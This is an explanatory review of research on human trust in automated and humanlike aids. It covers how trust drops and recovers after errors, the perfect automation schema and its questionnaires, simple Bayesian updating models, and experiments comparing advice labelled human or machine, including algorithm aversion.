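# Humanlike and machinelike aids: how trust changes after errors

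## Trust, reliance and what it means to judge an error harshly

Research on trust in automation, a field shared by psychologists and engineers, studies how people decide whether to act on what a machine tells them, and part of it concerns the machine's mistakes. For example, an airport baggage screener deciding whether to open a suitcase might receive the recommendation "clear" but see a knife inside. The recommendation could come from a computer program that prints it on the screen, an animated face that speaks it, or a colleague at the next desk. Does the screener lose more trust in the computer than in the colleague after the same mistake? If so, does the talking face lose as much trust as the computer, or as little as the colleague?

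Since the early 2000s, researchers have disagreed about whether people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. The disagreement is partly about how people respond to machines and partly about what "harshly" means. Trusting a machine less, forgiving it less and using it less are different results, but researchers can easily report one as another.

### The terms

An aid, or advisor, is a person or machine whose recommendation someone sees before making the final decision. The program, the talking face and the colleague are all aids. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does with the advice, which may be to follow it, shift an answer towards it or ignore it.

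Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, separate from behaviour, whereas other writers had defined it as a willingness to act or even as the act itself. They separate the two because other factors also affect whether people act on their trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The opposite presumably happens too, as when a screener with forty suitcases waiting follows a program without trusting it much. Experimenters usually measure trust with rating scales and reliance by recording decisions.

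Reliability is the share of an aid's recommendations that are correct, so an aid that judges 90 of 100 suitcases correctly has a reliability of 90%. Calibration is the match between that figure and people's trust or reliance. Overall reliability can hide differences between conditions. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) gave students a simulated periscope and an aid that identified ships. The aid was right half the time overall, but always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog. A student who followed it on a random half of the trials would match its overall reliability but be poorly calibrated, because good calibration meant following it in clear weather and overruling it in fog. Carter and colleagues therefore measure calibration by how accurately people use the aid.

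People also have to judge an aid's reliability from what they see of it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. One memorable mistake can greatly change the perception even if the aid still judges 90 out of 100 suitcases correctly.

Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

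*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides, each visible for three quarters of a second, with advice from an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers measured misuse as the probability of a wrong answer when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability of a wrong answer when the aid was right. Misuse was more common, at .27 compared with .13 for disuse. These measures are rough because some of the soldiers were hard to spot, and people would have missed a few of them without an aid.

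Humanlikeness, which most of the literature calls anthropomorphism, is the degree to which a machine looks, sounds or behaves like a person, or to which people perceive it that way. People's perception can differ from the design, so careful experimenters check it. Carter and colleagues asked their students, who rated a humanoid avatar as more humanlike than a camera lens, and a voice that rose and fell as more humanlike than a monotone.

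### Three different comparisons

"People versus machines" covers three kinds of experiment, and they answer different questions.

In a labelled-advice experiment, everyone receives the same recommendations, including the same mistakes, but some participants read that the advice came from a program and others that it came from a person. Any difference in trust must then come from what people believe about programs and people, which makes this the cleanest test of whether the screener would treat the computer and the colleague differently. The weakness is that the "person" is only a description that the experimenter chooses. Dzindolet and colleagues described their human aid as the previous participant in the experiment, while other experimenters describe an expert. This choice can determine whether people appear to trust humans more than machines. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The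 (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, found that people trusted a human expert more than an AI, and the AI more than a human novice.

In another kind of experiment, the aid is always a machine, and the experimenter gives it a face, a voice, a name or better manners. A difference in trust shows the effect of making a machine more humanlike, but not how much people would have trusted a human advisor. It is also hard to add a human feature without adding something else. In one version of Carter and colleagues' periscope task, the aid's voice rose when its advice was doubtful. This is a humanlike way to speak, but it also gave users a warning that a flashing light could have given just as well.

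Comparing a machine with a real person comes closest to actual working conditions, but the results are the hardest to interpret. A real colleague hesitates, explains, and misjudges different suitcases than the machine does. If the screener ends up trusting the colleague more, the reason may be the advice itself rather than the fact that a person gave it.

Many studies vary both how humanlike the advisor is and whether it is a person. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) compared a computer, an avatar and a human agent, and *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) compared a computer, a smart speaker, a robot and a human. Comparing the computer with the robot gives evidence about humanlikeness, while comparing the robot with the human gives evidence about whether it matters that the advisor is a person.

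### Level, drop and recovery

The claim that people judge a machine's errors more harshly is about how far trust falls after an error, not how high it was to begin with. Some invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, illustrate the difference.

| Invented case | Machine, before and after the error | Person, before and after the error | Machine's drop minus person's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, then 70 | 80, then 70 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
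| B | 70, then 60 | 80, then 70 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

People can judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's and still end up trusting both advisors equally, if they trusted the machine more at first. They can also trust the machine less throughout, yet forgive its errors exactly as much as the person's.

A researcher who asked for ratings only after the error would mistake case A for equal treatment and case B for a ten-point penalty for machines. To measure the drop, an experimenter needs a rating from before the error, or a second group of participants who never see an error. The claim is about a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of the error depends on the type of advisor. Interactions usually take more participants to detect than a constant gap does, so it is worth checking the sample size before relying on a finding of "no difference in forgiveness". The choice of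 scale also matters a little, because drops that are equal in points differ slightly in proportion. A fall from 70 to 60 loses 14% of the starting trust, while a fall from 80 to 70 loses 12.5%.

Summaries can blur this distinction. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, reports that people are more likely to dismiss advice they believe comes from an AI, even where they would accept the same advice from a human. This is a difference in level, which is consistent with case B and is not evidence of harsher judgement after an error.

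When an aid makes repeated errors, the useful measure is how steeply trust falls, rather than the size of a single drop. Hapsari and colleagues had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with recommendations from agents whose reliability fell in steps from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. In each trial, people guessed alone, saw a recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer, so the experiment recorded both attitude and behaviour. Trust resilience, de Visser and colleagues' term for resistance to a breakdown in trust, would appear here as a flatter slope. By the last step, however, the agent is never right, so anyone who still trusts it is making a mistake. Lee and See call it poor resolution when large changes in an aid's capability produce only small changes in trust.

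Trust that falls further after an error can also recover faster. Suppose that in case A, where trust in the machine fell further, the aid gives twenty correct recommendations after its error, and trust climbs back to 88 for the machine but only 73 for the person. Whether people judged the machine harshly then depends on when the experimenter stops measuring trust.

Whether people keep using an aid can depend on more than how harshly they judge its errors. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing its perceived reliability with their own. Suppose the screener rates his or her own judgement at 65. In case A, the machine's rating falls further than the colleague's, but only to 70, so the screener keeps following the machine despite judging it more harshly. In case B, both ratings fall by ten points, the machine's to 60 and the colleague's to 70. The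 screener therefore drops the machine and keeps the colleague, which is disuse if the machine is in fact the better of the two.

Experiments show similar gaps between trust and reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, choosing which subsystems to leave on automatic control. One subsystem failed from time to time, but people rarely changed their choice, even right after a failure. Carter and colleagues cite an investment game in which people preferred machine partners with more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them. In their reading of the literature, humanlikeness has inconsistent and often small effects, usually only on people's ratings.

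### Where the two accounts conflict

One explanation is that people expect machines to perform almost without error. Researchers call this belief the perfect automation schema, a name that came out of the work of Dzindolet's group. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, describe it as high initial expectations together with low forgiveness after a failure. In case A, the machine's starting rating of 90 reflects the high expectations, and its fall of 20 points reflects the low forgiveness. People know that colleagues make mistakes, so a colleague's mistake is no great surprise, but the program's mistake contradicts what the screener believed about programs. The fall is steeper still for someone who holds the all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or does not work at all, because they take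 a single error to mean that the machine is broken. Lee and See give another reason why the colleague might keep more trust. Trust based on an understanding of someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on performance alone, and a program that prints one word gives the screener little besides performance to judge.

Some of the evidence for this account concerns differences between users. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a related questionnaire, reports that the researchers who developed the idea observed larger declines in trust after automation errors among people with a stronger schema. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it cannot show that people would judge a human advisor's errors less harshly, because everyone in such a comparison is rating a machine.

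The other account starts from how people respond to anything that resembles a person. De Visser and colleagues begin with two views in the literature, that people apply the same social norms to computers as to humans, and that they respond to machines in ways specific to machines. They propose that which view holds depends on how humanlike the aid is. On their account, the more an aid looks and behaves like a person, the more people tolerate its errors, as they would another person's. In their experiments, participants kept more trust in the humanlike agents as the agents' advice got worse.

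Both accounts predict that the plain computer loses more trust than the colleague, but they differ on the talking face. Suppose trust falls by 20 points after the computer's error and by 10 after the colleague's. If people see the talking face as a machine, trust in it should also fall by about 20 points, or by more if the face had raised their expectations, which Carter and colleagues think superficial humanlikeness can do at first. If people respond to it as they would to a person, the drop should be nearer 10. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the perfect automation schema is a belief about machines and doesn't specify what people count as a machine. Someone could accept the schema in full and add that a convincing enough face stops it from coming to mind.

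The premise that the two accounts share has a more serious problem. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues found that trust fell after a failure and then recovered, with no difference in forgiveness between human and automated advisors. In the glossary entry *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues name this pattern, which is case B. Trust in the AI is lower than trust in human experts throughout, but it falls and slowly recovers in the same way for both. Hapsari and colleagues, trying to replicate de Visser and colleagues, found that trust declined differently across their four agents but saw little evidence of resilience in any of them, including the human. If the computer and the colleague lose the same ten points of trust, there is no difference in the loss for a talking face to reduce. A humanlike machine might still keep more trust than a plain one, but the reason could not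 be that people forgive it as they would forgive a person.

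## The perfect automation schema and the questionnaires that measure it

In psychology, a schema is a set of general beliefs that people bring to a new case. A baggage screener who has never used a particular program still has ideas about what computer programs are like. Dzindolet's group built its theory on such ideas to try to explain disuse, in particular why people turn down help from machines that do the job better than they can.

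Some of the group's own results were hard to explain otherwise. In the experiment with the camouflaged soldier, people saw the aid's advice before answering and tended to follow it too much. In other experiments described by Dzindolet and colleagues, students decided whether a soldier was present before they saw the aid's answer. After 200 slides, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons, at 50 cents for each correct answer on ten random trials. Of the students who had just learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and others, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

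### From high expectations to disuse

The theory's explanation begins with people expecting a machine to be right nearly all the time. Students in one of the group's early experiments expected an automated aid to be right about 93% of the time and a human aid about 77%. An error contradicts this expectation, so people notice it and remember it better than the correct answers around it. When they later judge how reliable the aid is, they recall the errors easily and underestimate it. If they conclude that the aid is less reliable than they are, they stop using it, even when it is actually more reliable.

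*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies whose results fit the first half of this chain. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid.

The theory also depends on people expecting less of each other than of automation. The usual reference is a review by Madhavan and Wiegmann, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). According to *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, the review argues that people expect near-perfect performance from automation and therefore pay too much attention to its errors, whereas they do not expect their human partners to be perfect.

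The difference could come from how people and programs fail. A colleague who misses a knife late in a shift may be tired, but a program doesn't get tired. If it clears a suitcase with a knife in it, the most likely explanation is a fault in the program, and it will presumably clear the next suitcase like that one too. This is a fairly good argument for taking the program's error more seriously than the colleague's.

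Trust also depends on which errors the screener can see, with or without a schema. Without an answer key, screeners notice the program's mistakes only when the right answer is obvious, as with the knife, and they miss mistakes they would also have made. The errors they catch are therefore mostly ones they would not have made themselves, so they seem better than they are when compared with the program. The same would happen with a colleague's advice, so this could explain why people prefer their own judgement but not why they would forgive a colleague more readily than a machine.

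### What ordinary learning predicts

Much of the chain can happen without any distortion of attention or memory. Suppose people treat an expectation as a record of past trials. Someone who expects a machine to be right 93% of the time, and holds that expectation with the strength of ten trials, reasons as though the machine had been right 9.3 times out of 10. One error makes this 9.3 out of 11, or 84.5%. If the same user expects 77% from a person, one error lowers the expectation to 7.7 out of 11, or 70%. In general, an expectation *p* worth *n* trials falls to *np*/(*n* + 1) after one error. This is the beta-binomial model, which follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

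The machine loses 8.5 points and the person loses 7, although the user has applied the same rule to both. Each loses exactly one eleventh of its starting value, so the machine falls further only because it started higher.

In this model, the machine also takes longer to recover from the error. It needs about 13 correct answers in a row to return to 93%, while the person needs only three or four to return to 77%. This is because correct answers from a supposedly excellent machine provide little new information, though an observer might conclude that the user was holding a grudge against it.

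The machine still ends well ahead, at 84.5% against 70% for the colleague. If both expectations count for the same number of trials and both advisors perform equally well, further experience narrows the gap but never reverses it. A user who drops the machine after one error but keeps the colleague must therefore be revising expectations in some other way.

The user may hold the expectation of the machine only weakly. If the 93% is worth two trials instead of ten, a single error takes it to 1.86 out of 3, or 62%, which is below the person's 70%. The machine falls below that 70% whenever its expectation is worth about three trials or fewer. Holding such a weak expectation could be quite reasonable for someone who has met hundreds of colleagues and never used a screening program.

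The other possibility is all-or-none belief. A user might think that a machine either works and is right 99% of the time, or is broken and is right only 50% of the time. To expect 93% reliability overall, this user must be about 88% sure that the machine works. But an error is 50 times as likely from a broken machine as from a working one. After a single error, the user's estimate of the chance that the machine is broken rises from 12% to 87%, and the expected reliability drops to 56%.

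The table compares these cases. The last column shows where each user ends up after 20 trials with an advisor that is right 80% of the time.

| What the user believes at first | Start | After one correct answer | After one error | After 16 correct answers and 4 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, worth ten trials | 77% | 79.1% | 70.0% | 79.0% |
| Machine, worth ten trials | 93% | 93.6% | 84.5% | 84.3% |
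| Machine, worth two trials | 93% | 95.3% | 62.0% | 81.2% |
| Machine, either working or broken | 93% | 95.8% | 56.1% | 52.9% |

The user with the weak expectation overreacts at first but soon gets close to the truth. The all-or-none user does not, because this user doesn't consider that a working machine might be right only 80% of the time. After four errors in 20, the user concludes that the machine is broken and undervalues a useful aid. All-or-none belief does the most harm when an aid is good but regularly wrong. If the machine had made one error and then given five correct answers, the same user would have been back at about 90%.

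A steep drop in trust can therefore be an unbiased response to errors. If the screener expected the program to be 93% reliable and it is actually 80% reliable, trust should fall, and it should fall further than trust in a colleague whom the screener expected to be 77% reliable. A better sign of bias is an estimate that ends up below the aid's actual record. In the simple model, high expectations leave the estimate above the record (84.3% in the table).

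This makes one common use of the theory look incomplete. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper on how people use imperfect aids, notes that decision makers often underestimate an aid's reliability, and suggests that the perfect automation schema may be the reason. But expecting perfection alone would make people overestimate the aid. To explain an underestimate, the theory must also assume that people give errors more weight than correct answers, or that they think in all-or-none terms. If each of the four errors counted three times, for example, the user who started at 93% with the strength of ten trials would end at about 67%. The underestimate comes from the extra weight on errors, so that is the part of the theory that needs evidence.

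Under this model, it is also harder to explain by expectations alone why 81% of the students bet on themselves, because a starting expectation worth ten trials hardly matters after 200 slides. If the aid was right on 180 of them, a student who first expected it to be right 93% of the time would now estimate 90.1%, and one who first expected 77% would estimate 89.4%. The students had also heard how many errors they and the aid had made. Either the aid's errors affected them far more than its correct answers, or they chose for some reason other than reliability. When students in one of these experiments explained their choice in writing, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Most of the others must have had another reason, perhaps a wish to earn the reward by their own work.

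### How far people's estimates move

Researchers can measure how much weight people give an expectation, expressed as a number of trials. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, did this with 240 people who used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right, and what their estimate would become after a correct answer and after an incorrect one. Someone who starts at 80% and would move to 82.5% after a correct answer or 70% after an incorrect one gives the initial estimate the weight of seven trials.

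The participants then did ten trials of each task, and after each trial they saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the model prescribed. At that rate, the estimate for the machine that starts at 93%, weighted as if it came from ten trials, would drop to about 89% after an error instead of the model's 84.5%.

This is an underreaction, which counts against the idea that a machine's errors have an outsized effect but does not refute it. The figure of one half is a single slope for correct answers and errors together, so people may still have responded more strongly to errors than to correct answers. All the advice also came from an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have revised their view of a human advisor any faster.

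Biswas and colleagues also found that expectations depended on recent experience with the same assistant. For every ten points higher that participants rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next, even though its accuracy was 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. People with a stronger general tendency to trust automation also gave higher starting ratings. A general belief about machines may well set the first expectation, but by the second task people were partly judging the assistant on its recent performance.

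### Two beliefs in one questionnaire

If the theory is right, people who hold the schema more strongly should lose more trust when a machine errs. Researchers had no questionnaire to test this until Huber, Lee and colleagues developed one in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). Later papers usually cite it under the name of Stephanie Merritt, a member of the team.

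Respondents rate their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Some statements measure high expectations, such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." Others measure all-or-none belief, such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust.

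All-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after the aid's errors, but high expectations did not. Answers to the two sets of questions were also only weakly related. Huber and colleagues concluded that the two sets probably measured separate beliefs, and that the all-or-none questions were the better measure of the schema.

This is a problem for the theory as Dzindolet's group stated it, since the chain begins with high expectations. But the updating model predicts much the same pattern. Suppose one user expects 93% and another expects 80%, and both expectations are worth ten trials. After one error, the first user's expectation falls by 8.5 points and the second's by 7.3. A study with ordinary rating scales would be unlikely to detect that difference of about one point. The all-or-none user's expectation in the table falls by 37 points. If people reason roughly as the model describes,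 all-or-none belief should predict falls in trust, and high expectations should hardly predict them.

The weak relation between the two beliefs also matters because the schema is supposed to combine them. The correlation between the two factors was 0.05 in one of the 2015 samples and 0.38 in the other. If the beliefs were unrelated, a quarter of people would be above the median on both. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the share would be 26% with a correlation of 0.05 and 31% with a correlation of 0.38. So people who expect a lot from machines were not much more likely than others to reject a machine after an error.

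### Later work on the scale

Later studies have given less consistent results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* used the questionnaire with 475 online respondents. This time the two factors correlated at 0.60, and the two-factor structure fitted the answers poorly. The researchers also had to drop the reverse-worded statements, as the 2015 team had done.

The answers to each half were not very consistent either. Cronbach's alpha, which rises as people answer statements on the same subject more consistently, was 0.69 for high expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none belief. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, because an unreliable scale makes real relationships look weaker. With an alpha of 0.64, a true correlation of 0.50 between all-or-none belief and some perfectly measured outcome would appear as about 0.40.

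Respondents in this sample averaged 2.65 on high expectations and 2.70 on all-or-none belief, both below the midpoint of 3, while their general tendency to trust machines averaged 3.92. The typical respondent trusted machines but mildly disagreed that they are always accurate or that one error means they are broken. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, only about a third of respondents scored above the midpoint on each belief. These results can be consistent with the early finding that students expected 93%, because someone who expects 93% can still reject a statement containing "always". But they suggest that only a minority hold the schema in its literal form, at least among online workers in the late 2010s.

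Gibson and colleagues tried to fix the measurement problem by writing new statements for both parts of the schema. Their version was more reliable, but it did only about as well as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. Unreliable measurement was evidently not the main limit on the old scale's predictions, at least for those three outcomes.

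Three studies found nearly the reverse of the 2015 result. In all three, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, and all-or-none belief was not associated with higher trust. In two of the studies, people worked with a simulated robot. In the third, F-16 pilots gave their views of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls to keep the aircraft from flying into the ground.

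These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different outcomes. The studies with robots and pilots related the schema to how much people trusted a machine, while Huber and colleagues related it to how far trust fell after errors. High expectations could easily raise trust without making it fall further after errors. The complacency study supports this reading. In that study, high expectations correlated with general trust in machines (0.35), while all-or-none belief had almost no correlation with it (−0.04).

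The same study asked people how often they would check on a machine in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. People with higher expectations said they would check less often (a correlation of −0.25), and all-or-none belief again made no clear difference. The two halves of the questionnaire therefore seem to relate to different risks. Someone who expects a lot of a machine may fail to monitor it, which can lead to misuse, while someone with all-or-none beliefs may abandon it after a mistake, which can be disuse. Adding the two scores together would group people who have nearly opposite problems.

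High expectations might help people track an aid's performance. In one baggage-screening experiment, 225 people searched 200 X-ray images for weapons with automated aids of different reliability. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly to changes in reliability, whether the aid got better or worse. If their trust fell further than other people's when the aid got worse, at least part of that fall correctly reflected the aid's lower reliability.

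### The schema and AI systems

Writers on AI have taken up the schema, often to explain behaviour without measuring the belief. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a 2024 paper, applies it to early users of ChatGPT, many of whom trusted the chatbot's output before it became widely known that it made up references. The paper explains this trust by people's common assumption that a machine is perfect when they have no information about it, but also suggests that users had a lot to gain from an assistant that worked. Users who believed ChatGPT was nearly infallible should have lost a lot of trust at the first invented reference, while those who mainly found it convenient might have kept using it.

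Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) used the questionnaire in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of robots with AI. Each of 118 students travelled with a robot partner through a virtual town, ahead of a convoy. At each of 24 stops, the robot sent a text message saying whether the place was safe or threatening, and the student rated their confidence in its judgement. The robot explained its verdicts to half of the students with physical evidence, such as heat from a fire, and to the other half with psychological evidence, such as signs of stress in people's faces.

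All-or-none belief was among the more robust predictors of lower trust in the robot. This is consistent with the schema, but the students never learned whether the robot's verdicts were correct and could only see whether they fitted the scene. Trust was generally lower when the verdict and the scene disagreed, as when the robot said that a run-down street with broken windows and angry people was safe. People with all-or-none beliefs may have taken such cases as errors and stopped trusting the robot. They may equally have distrusted it from the start, and we can't determine which from averages over all 24 stops.

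Lin and colleagues found that people's general attitudes to automation and robots were only weakly related to trust when the robot relied on physical evidence, and mattered more when it read faces and voices. They had expected the schema questionnaire to predict trust mainly in the physical-evidence condition, because the questionnaire's statements are about machines doing machine-like things. Beliefs about machines can apparently still affect trust when a machine does something that people usually do.

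Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, also used the schema to study a security robot, this time one with the authority to harm people. Their 316 participants watched a two-minute video of the robot and then rated their trust. Because participants gave ratings only after the video, the study can show who trusts such a robot but not whose trust falls.

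### What the correlations cannot show

Even the 2015 result, which does concern falls in trust, has another possible explanation. People who agree that a machine with one error is broken may be just as quick to give up on a colleague, a restaurant or a car mechanic. In that case the questionnaire would measure a general lack of patience. Researchers could check this simply by having people also rate a statement such as "If a colleague makes an error, he or she is incompetent", and testing whether the machine version still predicts trust in machines after accounting for the human version.

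It is also unclear whether the belief causes the loss of trust. Years of using unreliable software may teach people both to believe that machines either work or don't and to lose trust quickly when a new one fails. To show that the belief itself makes trust fall, an experimenter would have to change it, for instance by teaching a random half of the participants that good aids make occasional errors, and then show everyone the same mistake.

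Most of this evidence concerns ratings, and the findings may not hold for reliance. In a medical screening task, for example, users' characteristics predicted how much they trusted an automated aid but did not significantly predict whether they used it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, compared trust questionnaires with actual use of automation, but they had only 17 aviators. In a sample that small, a correlation has to be about 0.48 or larger to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study could easily miss a real but moderate link.

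## Early experiments in which advice was labelled human or automated

Questionnaires can identify users who quickly lose trust in a machine, but researchers need a human advisor in the same experiment to tell whether those users judge machines more harshly than people. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues added one to the camouflaged-soldier task, and in 2002 they reported three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Some students learned their help would come from a "contrast detector", a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. Others learned it would come from the previous participant, presumably a student much like them.

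### Expecting more of the detector and using it less

Before the first slide, students predicted how many of the 200 their aid would get wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues report that students expected an average of 14.19 errors from the detector and 46.17 from the previous participant, which correspond to the expected accuracies of 93% and 77%. The instructions had warned everyone that the aid was not perfect. About half the slides contained a soldier, so guessing would produce about 100 errors, and an expectation of 46 was a fairly low estimate of a fellow student's ability. High expectations of machines may not be universal, though. A 1973 study found that people initially had negative expectations of automation, perhaps because of the state of computers at the time.

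Students underused the automated aids more than the human ones, although their expectations should have made them more willing to rely on the detector than on the previous participant. Most students preferred their own answers anyway, even just after learning that the aid was far better than they were. The group proposed the perfect automation schema to explain how students could expect so much of a machine and then rely on it less than on a person.

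Together, the two findings suggest that trust in the detector fell steeply, but they do not measure the fall, because the first is a predicted number of errors and the second is a bet on whose answers will earn more coupons. A direct test would compare estimates of the aid's errors before and after the 200 slides, under both labels.

The bet also reflects more than trust. When students in one of the experiments explained why they had relied on themselves, 24 of those with a human aid (44%) mentioned something like a moral obligation, compared with 9 of those with an automated aid (17%). One student thought it more "fair" for the coupons to depend on his or her own performance. Students may feel worse about benefiting from another student's work than from a computer's. This scruple should have led to more disuse of the human aid. If it was common in all the experiments, students must have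 had other, fairly strong reasons for rejecting the automated aid.

Some of the self-reliance was also sensible. Among students whose aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% correctly explained that they would not earn more by relying on it.

The bet was also all or nothing, whereas someone at work can follow an aid when unsure and ignore it otherwise. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied this more flexible use with aids that were right 93% of the time, the accuracy the Oklahoma students had expected of the detector. They compared people's performance with seven statistical models of how two judgements can be combined. People often benefit less from such aids than they would if they combined the aid's judgements with their own ideally, so they may not get the full benefit of an aid even when it is as accurate as they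 expect.

### Errors that people can see

The group's 2003 studies, which found that people came to distrust even a reliable aid after watching it err, also looked for ways to prevent this. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a review, people stopped disusing a better aid when they received continuous feedback on how it was doing compared with them, without seeing its individual decisions. (The third of the studies concerned explanations of why an aid might err, which belong with trust repair.)

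It is odd that hiding the decisions helps. If every error counts the same, someone who knows that they made 40 errors and the aid made 20 has enough information to choose between the two, and watching the errors happen should add nothing. If people rely on the aid less after watching, either the errors stick in their memory, as the schema theory holds, or people learn something from *which* slides the aid got wrong.

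Two experiments from 2006 tested the second possibility. In the first, people searched for targets with an automated aid that missed some of them, either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, the aid erred on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or reported targets that were not there. Errors on easy trials damaged trust more and made people disagree with the aid more on difficult trials, where they needed it most. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a later experiment in which people sorted shapes. They were more likely to seek automated help when the task was difficult, and the help influenced them more.

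It is usually reasonable to judge a colleague by errors on easy pictures, because people tend to find the same pictures easy. A colleague who misses a soldier standing in the open will probably miss one behind a bush. But a contrast detector might miss the soldier in the open because his uniform matches the grass, and still find the one behind the bush. A user who assumes that the pictures people find easy are also easy for the detector will underrate it. This assumption would make people too harsh on machines even if they didn't believe machines were perfect.

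*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tested, trial by trial, whether an aid's failure lowers trust more when the person could have managed alone, and whether its success raises trust more when the person had first been wrong. Seventy-five people studied a series of images and then did 40 trials in which they identified which of two images they had seen. On each trial they chose an image, received the aid's recommendation, chose again and rated their trust. To test the effect of failures, the study compared trials on which a person switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice with trials on which the first answer, the advice and the final answer were all wrong. Both the aid's performance relative to the person's own and the final outcome influenced how people adjusted their trust.

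However, the comparison for failures mixes two experiences. A person who starts right and ends wrong has seen the aid fail at something they could do, but has also given up a correct answer because of its advice. Anyone might resent that, whether the advisor was human or automated.

Everyone in these studies of easy errors had an automated aid, so the studies cannot show whether people would lose less trust in a human who made the same error. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) compared human and robot teammates. Participants monitored a simulated search of an office building for things such as terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs. They worked with two teammates at a time, which they believed to be two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. After a teammate had made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with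 its next recommendations if they thought it was human than if they thought it was a robot, which the schema does not predict.

People may see an obvious miss by a person as carelessness, which is hard to excuse, and an obvious miss by a robot as a limitation of its sensors. But a lower rate of agreement after the error means a larger drop only if participants had agreed with both kinds of teammate about equally beforehand. Ross also found that the reliability of one teammate affected how far people trusted and relied on the other, and the size and direction of this effect depended on whether the pair were humans or robots. The result might be different with only one advisor on the screen. Still, it is direct evidence that people don't always make more allowance for a person than for a robot.

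### Betting on a forecast

The best-known experiments on seeing a machine err are about forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied why people so often choose a human forecast over a more accurate statistical one. They suggest that people who choose a bad detour themselves will dismiss the mistake, but will stop trusting a GPS that makes the same one.

In three of the five studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw information about real past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and parents' education, and predicted each one's later success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as each state's population rank and number of major airports.

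In each of the four studies that varied people's experience, one group saw a series of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made their own forecasts and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The series had 15 forecasts in the admissions task and 10 in the airline task. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would decide their bonus. In the main version of the admissions task, the bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth. In the airline task, it depended on a single forecast, worth $1 if perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

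In all but the last study, the "human" was the participant. In the last, each of 354 people was matched with someone from the first study, saw the same information that person had seen, and chose between that person's forecasts and the model's. This comes closest to the baggage screener's choice between a program and a colleague.

The model's forecasts were more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet in all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

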